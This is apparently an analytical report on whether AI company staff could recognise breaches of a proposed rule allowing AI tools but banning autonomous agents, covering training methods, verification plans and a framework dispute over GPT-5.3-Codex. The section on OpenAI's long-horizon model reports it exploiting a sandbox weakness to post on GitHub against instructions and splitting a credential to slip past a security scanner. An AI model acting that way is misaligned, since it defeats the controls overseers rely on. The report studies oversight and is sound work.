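# Tool training, agent training and employee reporting: can AI staff recognize a violation?

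## Why a tools-only rule would rely on employees

A tools-only rule is a law, treaty or company commitment that permits developers to build AI tools but forbids them to build general autonomous agents. A tool is an AI system that answers a question or does a bounded task when someone asks, and leaves decisions about further action to a person. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, navigation software that displays a route is a tool, while software that books the trip, rebooks it when the airline cancels and pays from the traveller's account is much closer to an agent.

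No government or company appears to have adopted a tools-only rule as of December 2026. Enforcing one would require knowing what happens inside AI companies, and several plans for enforcing limits on AI rely on the companies' own staff to report it. These plans assume that staff would recognize a violation. That assumption needs testing because developers train tools and agents with overlapping methods.

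### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction into debates about AI risk in 2011 and developed it in a longer essay soon afterwards. Many people who worried about advanced AI at the time expected a very capable system to pursue goals, and thought the main problem was to give it the right ones. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software does not work that way. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

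Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by the instructions they follow. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The tool then displays the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky believed they could do so with nearly all the software of his day. In one of his examples, IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but the same program could list its candidate answers with a score beside each. Anyone classifying Watson would therefore have to know how its operators had set it up.

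In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Karnofsky at length and argues, partly on economic grounds, that tool AI is unstable. A person who approves every step becomes the slowest part of the process, and holds the software back more as it improves. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. At some point a buyer will prefer a faster agent, even if it is worse in other respects. Branwen also cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. By about 2007 the human partners were losing games through their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

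Branwen also argues that learning to act improves a system's answers, because the system can learn which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database or run a program. An agent can always decline to act, so Branwen adds that it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. That condition matters to the argument about ability, but a reader can accept the economic argument without it. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

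The economic argument is the bigger problem for a tools-only rule. A company bound by the rule would face economic pressure in each product it sold and could give in gradually, first having a person approve every action, then every batch of actions, then only the finished work. Staff might never see a particular day when the company started an agent project.

### Proposals to limit development

The proposal closest to a tools-only rule comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (Aguirre, 2025). He writes that existing systems may have one or two of these, and may be capable but narrow, or general but in constant need of supervision. He wants governments to stop developers from building systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, and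 to encourage what he calls Tool AI, which supports human decisions and stays under human control.

Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents. His examples of Tool AI include advanced coding assistants and even "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so his line falls in the middle of what most people call agents. To enforce it, he proposes that governments account for the computation used in AI, cap the amount that developers may use in training and operation, and impose strict liability on those who combine autonomy, generality and capability. Inspectors could check the cap by monitoring chips, but liability would depend on someone's judgment of how autonomous, general and capable a system is.

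*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt AI training above a fixed size and prohibit research that advances general capabilities. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build AI for particular applications such as medical diagnosis. The treaty does not use a test that separates tools from agents, but the world it describes would have many tools and no new general agents of the kind Scher and colleagues fear. They write that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

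Two later proposals show the state of the political debate at the end of 2026. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence mainly by capability, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers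 can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They also cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing their own training in September as a reason for common standards, which is an example of the economic pressure Branwen describes.

Neither proposal separates tools from agents. Because the tools-only rule is still only an idea, nobody has had a breach of it to report. Evidence about how employees would behave under it has to come from disputes over other AI rules and from fields with a longer history of reporting, such as finance and aviation.

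### Why verification plans include employees

A state that gave up building agents would want assurance that its rivals had done the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), by a group based largely at the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed account of the options for verifying AI agreements. It is a working paper that draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and it had not yet gone through formal peer review. According to the paper, verifiers must check that the computing a developer declares is what the developer claims it to be, and that no large-scale computing goes undeclared.

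Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. The three hardware layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies.

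The hardware is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around these layers until engineers make substantial progress on many research problems. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology and has many precedents, so a government that had to verify an agreement soon would rely on employees.

A tools-only rule adds another reason to rely on employees. The technical layers are meant to establish which models, data and code a developer used, so that someone can test them. But an inspector might confirm every line of a training program and still not know whether the company intended to produce a coding assistant or an agent. An employee who attended the planning meetings might know what the company was planning to build.

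Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reaches a similar view about secret projects. He catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, grouped them by target and ranked each group by informally weighing benefits against drawbacks. Whistleblowers rank first for covert projects, and he concludes that they and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find such projects, partly because the research can require very little hardware. He cites an estimate by his colleague Peter Barnett that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size.

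He would make reporting both possible and attractive. His model is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families.

Scher was also the first-named author of the draft treaty, so his ranking is not independent support for it. The ranking also applies to hidden projects, while a tools-only rule would mostly bind known companies. For those companies, he puts more trust in automated monitoring, such as software that reviews a company's code and flags prohibited research. But he leaves open which research a treaty would prohibit. Whoever configured the software would need to know this, and so would an employee deciding whether to report.

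The main weakness of whistleblower programmes, according to Baker and colleagues, is that their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. A small team of believers is less likely to include someone who objects than a project with hundreds of staff. Scher's analysis suggests that the problem could get worse. He expects a criminal ban to cut the effort that goes into frontier research to perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative, and the researchers who stayed would presumably be those least troubled by the work. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the research, which could leave a project with hardly any staff to witness a violation.

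### Article X of the draft treaty

Much of the tenth article of Scher and colleagues' treaty is about protecting whistleblowers. It covers anyone who "in good faith" gives a government or the treaty's coalition credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. The protections extend to employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers, and to relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of them.

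Governments would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, visa cancellation and violence. Non-disclosure agreements and other contract terms would have no force where they restrict protected disclosures. The treaty's technical body would run confidential reporting channels that allow anonymity, and member states would offer asylum and safe passage.

The drafters give several reasons for going this far. Satellites and intercepted communications may miss a secret project, especially one inside a military facility. The possibility that an insider will talk also deters violations. People who work on a forbidden project may themselves fear the result, so a treaty that makes reporting safer and easier could persuade some of them to speak up. The drafters also took nuclear agreements as a warning, observing that international safeguards encourage insiders to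 report, but that neither those safeguards nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from a government determined to punish them. They considered paying informants but noted the political difficulty that a state might see this as bribing its citizens to defect.

An employee's report, if it contains credible information about dangerous activity, can lead to a challenge inspection, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. The treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus. The employee's account would therefore have to persuade both governments, one of which might be the one under suspicion.

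### What has to happen before anyone reports

For any of these protections to matter, an employee has to notice the facts, judge that they break the rule, and decide to speak. An engineer at a company allowed to build coding assistants but not agents might notice that a new model now works through long programming tasks in training, with no person involved until the end. She then has to judge whether the company is improving a permitted assistant or building a forbidden agent. Only if she concludes, or at least seriously suspects, that it is building an agent does she have to choose between staying silent and risking her job by reporting it.

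Most of Article X concerns the decision to report. Anonymity, asylum and the ban on retaliation reduce the risk for somebody who already believes that a violation has occurred, but they do much less for an engineer who is still unsure. Scher addresses her problem more directly by recommending that authorities teach researchers the rules, the penalties and the routes for reporting. He expects this to be fairly cheap and to strengthen whistleblowing. But teaching helps only to the extent that the rule is clear enough to teach, and "build tools, not agents" may leave an honest expert in doubt even when she knows every fact about the project.

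The following chapters cover how employees judge whether a project breaks the rule and how that judgment affects their decision to speak up. An employee who cannot say which rule her employer has broken has less reason to risk reporting it, and her manager can dismiss her concern more easily. She may also accept the manager's answer, since the people who tell her the project is only a better assistant may well believe it.

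## How training a tool differs from training an agent, and where the two merge

An engineer who suspects that her company is building an agent would probably start with what she can see at work, such as the training code, the tasks and the scores. Researchers can formally distinguish training a model to answer from training it to act, but developers can move from one to the other in small steps, some of which hardly change the code.

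Developers usually build a language model in phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to score higher. Each attempt, from the starting prompt to the final score, is an episode. The number of steps in an episode is the horizon, written T.

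### The formal distinction

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compare the two kinds of training in a survey of more than five hundred works. In single-response training, the model reads one prompt and writes one response, and the episode ends there, so T = 1. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J_{\text{trad}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,r(a)\,\right]$$

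The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with those parameters, which gives each possible response a probability. One response drawn from the policy is $a$, and $r(a)$ is its score, which may come from a person, a second model or a checking program. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the responses the model might give, so $J_{\text{trad}}(\theta)$ is the model's average score.

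Agentic reinforcement learning has a horizon above 1. The model acts, the environment changes or returns some information, and the model acts again. Training now tries to maximise:

$$J_{\text{agent}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_{T-1}\,\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ now averages over trajectories. At each step $t$, from $0$ to $T - 1$, the environment is in state $s_t$, which for a coding task would include the contents of every file, and the model takes action $a_t$. The reward $R_t$ depends on both the state and the action. Finishing the task earns the main reward, the developer may add smaller ones for progress, and every other step earns zero. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count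 for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward at the hundredth step counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward at the first.

The model also observes only part of the state at each step, such as the file it has just opened, and must act without access to the contents of the other files. Zhang and colleagues divide its actions into text, which does not change the environment, and actions that fetch new information or change the environment, such as running a search or deleting a file.

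Despite these differences, single-response training is a special case of agentic training. If T = 1, the sum contains only the first reward, $R_0$, which leaves the average of a single score. Zhang and colleagues call single-response training a "degenerate" decision problem. A developer can write one training program for both and set the maximum number of steps to 1 for single responses or to a larger number, such as 100, for agents.

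The sum over steps often contains only one score as well. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes training models at Apple in four environments, with a reward only at the end of an episode, for completing the task. In one environment the model had several turns to write Python code that passed a set of tests. In the others it operated a phone, called software tools or rearranged objects in a simulated home. The researchers used the same mathematical description and training method for all four, and changed little in the prompts beyond the wording for actions.

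### One coding assistant in six stages

Imagine a company that sells a coding assistant and keeps improving it. The table follows the assistant through six stages of training. The company and its labels are invented as an illustration, but published projects resemble most of the stages. Some of the terms need explaining:

- Unit tests are small programs that check whether code does what it should.
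- A repository is the collection of files that make up a software project.
- A shell is a text interface for running almost any command on a computer.
- A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.

| Stage | Horizon | Actions | Reward | What the team calls it | What changed in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning on code completions | None, because the model only imitates | Writes the next few lines | None; the model learns to match examples | Autocomplete | A fine-tuning script and a file of examples |
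| 2. One-shot reinforcement learning | T = 1 | Writes one whole program | 1 if the program passes every unit test, otherwise 0 | Better code generation | A program that runs the tests and returns a score |
| 3. Running tests and retrying | Up to 11: ten tool calls and a final answer | Writes code, runs tests, revises | The same kind of tests, after the last revision | An assistant that checks its work | A loop that shows the model its test results, with a limit of ten calls |
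| 4. Fixing issues in a whole repository | Tens to hundreds | Any shell command | 1 if the repository's tests pass at the end, otherwise 0 | A bug-fixing assistant, or a coding agent | An isolated computer for each episode, a shell tool and a higher limit |
| 5. Tasks across several context windows | Hundreds or more | Shell commands, plus condensing its own history | Tests at the end of a much longer task | An assistant for large projects | A routine that condenses the history, and longer time limits |
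| 6. Browsers and general office work | Tens to hundreds, or more | Clicks, searches, edits records, sends messages | A check of the application's final state, or a grade from a second model | An everyday assistant | New task files and connections to applications |

At stage 1, a person decides whether to accept each suggestion, so the product is plainly a tool. At stage 6, few people would call the model a tool if it works unsupervised. Staff could reasonably disagree about when the company began building an agent. An engineer who goes by the horizon would pick stage 3, when the model first responds to the results of its own actions. Another might pick stage 5, because by then nobody checks the work for hours at a time. A lawyer worried about general agents might accept everything before stage 6.

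*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from researchers at Amazon, takes a single model through several of these stages. The researchers fine-tuned an open model with 106 billion parameters, then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. In the coding stage, the model writes one program for each problem, and software runs up to 50 tests on it. The reward is 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise. In the later coding-agent stage, the model works on an isolated computer where its only tool runs shell commands. It may run tens to hundreds of commands before software runs the task's tests and again awards 1 or 0. Because the scoring is so similar, an employee who read only the scoring rules would struggle to tell which stage had produced an agent.

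The learning algorithm would not help her much either. Chang and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, to train the model to follow instructions in a single response. They then used it, with some adjustments, for the general-agent and coding-agent stages. The equipment is a better clue, because every reward in the coding-agent stage requires starting an isolated computer, running a long episode and then running a test suite, which takes far more time and computing than single-response training. The staff who run the computers might notice the change before those who write the scoring code.

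Moving from stage 4 to stage 6 can require almost no change to the code. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework, built at Salesforce, that connects a model to its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. To start on a new kind of work, a developer writes a short task file that specifies the tools, the instruction and the function that scores the result. The researchers used the same framework and settings to train agents to repair software, research questions on the web and carry out everyday business tasks such as placing orders and updating customer records.

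Each project began with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In software repair, its success rate rose from about 11 to about 43 per cent over 60 rounds of training, and its average output per episode grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Its success rate rose from about 22 to 52 per cent in web research and from about 48 to 55 per cent in business tasks. These figures come from the training runs, not a separate test, so they mainly show that the same kit can train all three kinds of agent. A reviewer comparing the projects would see new task files and an occasional new function for setting up or scoring a task.

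Stage 5 depends on context compaction. When an episode has nearly filled the context window, the system condenses the history to what matters for the task, and the model continues in a fresh window. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes that coding model as the first the company had natively trained to work this way. OpenAI reported that the model could work coherently over millions of tokens and that, in internal evaluations, it had spent more than 24 hours on tasks, fixing test failures as it went. The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* that the company did not describe those tasks in detail. Compaction also makes T harder to count, because an engineer could treat either each window or the whole task as an episode.

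Real projects don't always follow the order in the table. Chang and colleagues ran the general-agent stage before the coding-agent stage so that the model would learn general tool use and then specialise. OpenAI did something similar. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a base model that the company had trained on agentic tasks in software, mathematics, research, medicine, computer use and other areas. The launch post calls the finished product both an "agentic coding model" and a step towards a "reliable coding partner", and recommends it only for coding. An employee on the coding team could honestly describe her work as improving a coding product, even though the base model had already learned to act in other fields.

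### Why T = 1 fails as a boundary

A rule that allowed reinforcement learning only at T = 1 would be easy to state, but it would also rule out this training for products that nobody regards as agents. Suppose a maths tutoring model learns to use a calculator. It reads a question, sends a sum to the calculator, gets back a number and writes its answer, so the episode has T = 2. The episode also fits the rest of the formal definition, since the model lacks the result at first and uses an action to get it.

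The same rule would allow a lot of training that helps make agents. Chang and colleagues did single-response training in reasoning, coding and following instructions before any reinforcement learning with tools. They found that instruction training worked better on a model that had already learned to reason, and every later stage built on the result. A company could do all the single-response training under the rule and leave the tool training to somebody else.

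*Kimi-Dev* (2025), from a project supported by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained a model on a fixed sequence of software-repair steps. It learned to find bugs, repair code and reflect on its own work, and the researchers could then adapt it efficiently into an agent that chose its own steps.

Not all single-response training carries over so well. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, single-file programming problems, wrapped in a dummy repository to look like agent tasks. This did little to help the models fix issues in real repositories. Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to missing skills, because a single-file problem never requires a model to find its way around a large project. The steps in *Kimi-Dev* included locating bugs, which may explain the different result. So whether single-response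 training helps an agent seems to depend on what the model practises, and T does not record that.

T is also a poor measure of how much work a model does. In Chang and colleagues' coding stage, where T = 1, between 11 and 28 per cent of responses in each round hit the 64,000-token limit, so the team raised it to 128,000. Episodes in the general-agent stage involved many tool calls but averaged only about 14,000 to 16,500 tokens. Some single responses were therefore at least roughly four times as long as the average agent episode.

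A developer can change T without changing the work. Zhang and colleagues let one action stand for a sequence of smaller ones, so a model that writes a script of fifty commands and runs it once has taken one step. A rule about the horizon of reinforcement learning would also not cover fine-tuning, which has no horizon but can teach a model to behave as an agent by showing it recordings of other agents at work. About 40 per cent of the examples in Chang and colleagues' fine-tuning data came from their general-agent category.

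Whether a system's actions alter its environment does not reliably separate tools from agents. By that test a calculator would count as a tool, but so would the web research agent that Luo and colleagues trained, because it only searches and reads pages. That agent decides for itself what to look up, and by the end of training it was producing around 40,000 tokens per question. An assistant that saves a file just to run a test on it would count as an agent.

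### Whether coding skills carry over to other work

If training on code taught a model only to code, a tools-only rule could exempt that training. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether it does, and much of it concerns small models or transfer between different kinds of coding.

Xie and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies. They wanted to know which skills different programming jobs share, so they built four practice tasks, such as finding a function in a large repository from a short description. A stronger model, in most cases a version of Anthropic's Claude, solved the tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned weaker models on about 4,500 of the successful attempts. They used no reinforcement learning. The larger of the weaker models, with 32 billion parameters, then took three tests that were not part of its training:

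- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software issues, its score rose from 7.0 to 32.4 per cent.
- On writing tests that expose a bug, it rose from 9.0 to 16.9 per cent.
- On building code libraries, it rose from 8.3 to 13.5 per cent.

Narrower training sometimes made a model worse at other tasks. Xie and colleagues compared three datasets that covered only issue-fixing. All three made the 32-billion-parameter model much better at fixing issues, but two of them lowered its test-writing score from 9.0 per cent, one to 2.8 and the other to 4.4. The third raised it slightly, to 10.6 per cent.

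Small details of the training data mattered too. In some of the recorded attempts, the stronger model had put its reasoning in one message and its action in the next. A model trained on these recordings learned to write out its reasoning but stopped using tools. The problem went away when the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed. A change in the format of a data file can therefore determine whether a model uses tools at all, and hardly anyone would think to report such a change.

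Chang and colleagues measured how much training in general tool use improved coding. Their general-agent stage used about 2,000 tasks in simulated applications, such as creating a playlist in a music service. After it, the model scored 9.8 points higher on a test of handling requests from simulated retail customers, and 2.15 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of single-response programming problems. The coding-agent stage then added 2.28 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. These coding gains are small and come from a single sequence of training runs. The SWE-bench gain had disappeared by the end of the pipeline, and the team could not say which of the last two stages had undone it because they did not test the model between them.

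Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between more distant tasks in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained small models to plan trips within a budget by looking up flights, hotels and other details, then gave them a Wikipedia search tool and seven sets of factual questions. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 18.1 per cent before any of this training, 41.9 per cent after fine-tuning on travel planning, and 42.9 per cent after the most successful version of reinforcement learning. An equivalent model trained specifically for search averaged 38.5 per cent.

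Nearly all of that improvement came from fine-tuning, and three of the four versions of reinforcement learning left the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse at the questions than fine-tuning alone had. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised the average only from 8.6 to 11.5 per cent, while the best version of reinforcement learning took it to 25.6. How much long-horizon training helps seems to depend on how capable the model already is, and experiments on models this small may not predict what happens in the largest ones.

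The best evidence that coding agents remain specialised comes from *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026), which tested them in simulated business settings. Fluency in code helped the agents get things done in complex systems, but the paper concludes that they "still do not generalize to complex business workflows". It predicts that companies will keep needing special tools and safeguards for each field in the near term.

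None of the training studies measured a model's office work before and after agent training on code alone, which is the comparison a regulator would most want. Skills such as exploring files, calling tools and recovering from errors do appear to carry over to similar tasks, but learning them does not teach a model how a particular business works. An employee on a coding project therefore has some reason to think the work contributes to general agents, though her manager also has some reason to doubt it.

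### Turning a finished model into an agent with software

A company can also build an agent without training a model. A developer writes a program, often called a scaffold, that gives an existing model a goal, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action and returns the result, repeating these steps until the model indicates that the task is finished. The model only writes text, as it would in a chat. If the scaffold shows each proposed action to a person and waits for approval, the product is much closer to a tool.

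How well this works depends on the model. Before Chang and colleagues began reinforcement learning with tools, their model completed 74 per cent of tasks in a loop with simulated retail customers. Reinforcement learning in simulated applications raised that to 83.8 per cent. The model's earlier fine-tuning had included many examples of tool use.

Scaffolds can also widen what an agent does. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025), researchers added a visual web browser, web search and support for many file types to OpenHands, an open framework for coding agents. The resulting system kept its programming ability, and the researchers argue that a small set of such general capabilities is enough for the great majority of tasks. This is close to the move from stage 4 to stage 6, but it is made by people who write tools for the model and may never touch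 its training.

Sometimes the customer takes the last step in turning a tool into an agent. By default, OpenAI's Codex product runs the coding model in an isolated environment without network access and limits its changes to the files the user is working on. When OpenAI launched the cloud version, it kept network access off entirely, but after users asked for more flexibility, it let them turn access on for each project. An employee in model training might not know about this decision, since the same model is used with both settings. A rule that covered only training would miss the change. If a rule covered products, a company might change its model's legal status by altering a default.

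### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) also describes what happened when the company's staff used a general-purpose model built to work on its own over hours, days or even weeks. OpenAI credits the model with disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry.

According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they worked in. The new model often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only to the company's internal Slack, but the contest rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its entry on GitHub.

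In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the scanner never processed the whole credential. Each step could look harmless on its own. OpenAI concluded that safety staff need to watch the whole sequence of actions as well as each action separately.

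Existing tests had not caught this behaviour, so OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that can halt a session. It later restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This is OpenAI's account of its own model and includes no overall failure rates, but it suggests that staff could know a model had been trained for long tasks and still not know how far it would go without asking a person.

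OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long episodes, and trained the new model to remember them better, which presumably required practice on long episodes. The staff who did this wanted to make the model safer, but they may also have made it better at working alone for days. An employee who treated long training episodes as a sign that her company was building an agent would have to count these safety training episodes too.

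## What an employee must know before calling something a violation

Two kinds of doubt can stop an engineer from calling her company's conduct a violation. Factual doubt is about what the company did. Classification doubt is about whether the rule covers that conduct, and it can remain even when she knows every fact.

### Doubt within one project

Suppose an employee works on stage 5 of training the invented company's assistant, where the model learns to handle programming jobs that span several context windows. Suppose also that a tools-only rule forbids training a model for "long unattended tasks in software and office work".

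The employee may lack information. She maintains the routine that condenses the model's history, but another team runs the training, so she does not know whether an episode lasts ten minutes or ten hours, or whether a person checks the work partway through. These are doubts about facts, and the training logs would settle them. Other facts may not be in any log. If the company has never tested whether the assistant can do office work, someone would have to run the test to find out.

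Suppose the logs show that a typical episode lasts three hours and that nobody looks at the work until the end. She has to decide whether three hours is "long". The word is vague, meaning it has borderline cases. Most people would call a two-day task long and a two-minute task short, but they would disagree about some durations in between. A more precise log would not help her, because she already knows how long the episodes last.

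The words "software and office work" cause a different problem because they are ambiguous. The ban may cover long tasks in either field, in which case the project breaks it. Or it may cover only models trained for both, in which case the project is legal as long as the assistant sticks to code. Either reading would give her a definite answer, but she does not know which one the legislators meant.

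Vague and ambiguous rules both create classification doubt, leaving an employee unsure whether something is a violation even if she can see the company's records. Legislators could remove the ambiguity by changing "and" to "or". To remove the vagueness, they would have to set a number of hours or appoint someone to rule on doubtful cases before she could say whether three hours is too long.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

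In February 2026 a disagreement about an OpenAI coding model involved all of these problems. The rule came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the precautions it will take when a model reaches certain levels. The cybersecurity levels are High and, above it, Critical. A model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

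OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to launch with that label. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and may deceive them or sabotage their work. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group believed the company might also have broken SB 53, a Californian law that took effect in January. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that violates its own framework may also be breaking the law.

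The argument concerned two neighbouring columns in a table. In the safeguards column, for High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model by its own staff, and lists no other condition. In the risks column, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around the company's technical controls could undermine the company's handling of every other danger, but only "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

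The Midas Project read the safeguards entry literally and concluded that OpenAI owed the safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity. OpenAI read the two columns together. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its ambiguous wording could suggest that every High cybersecurity model needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for High models that also had long-range autonomy, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it.

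OpenAI's reading has some merit. A safeguard exists to deal with the risk listed beside it, and the risk OpenAI described arises only when a model can act on its own for a long time. However, the drafters stated that condition in the risk column and left it out of the safeguard column. Another table in the framework also weakens OpenAI's case, because it lists a misalignment report as a potential response whenever a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. The cybersecurity entry would add little to that rule if it also applied only to autonomous models.

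Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. But at least one careful outsider had found it confusing before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, which is the interpretation the Midas Project later adopted. It also noted that long-range autonomy might turn out to be the crucial condition.

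Even if everyone had accepted OpenAI's reading, they would still have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it. The definition gives no number of steps or hours. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations for this ability and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

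The other evidence in the system card is mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on hard problems after 50 million tokens and tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions, which we would not expect from a highly autonomous attacker.

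OpenAI handled uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so as a precaution it assumed that it was. It could not properly measure long-range autonomy either, but there it concluded from the lack of evidence that the safeguards did not apply. The framework does not make clear what to assume when a test is missing, and in this case the assumption determined whether the company had broken its own rule.

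The two readings also differed less in their consequences than the argument suggests. The framework lets a developer defend a model's safety by showing that it cannot carry out harmful tasks on its own. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have cited the model's lack of autonomy, but only in a formal safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for such a report.

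OpenAI's framework allows staff to request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and to raise concerns about violations. An employee who read the summary would have known roughly what the company knew about the model. To tell whether OpenAI had broken the rule, she would still have had to choose between two readings of a table, decide how much independence counts as long-range, and judge whether proxy tests were good enough to show that the model lacked it. Calvin and OpenAI's own staff disagreed after reading the same published documents.

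California did not publicly resolve the matter. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

### How critics reopened the question

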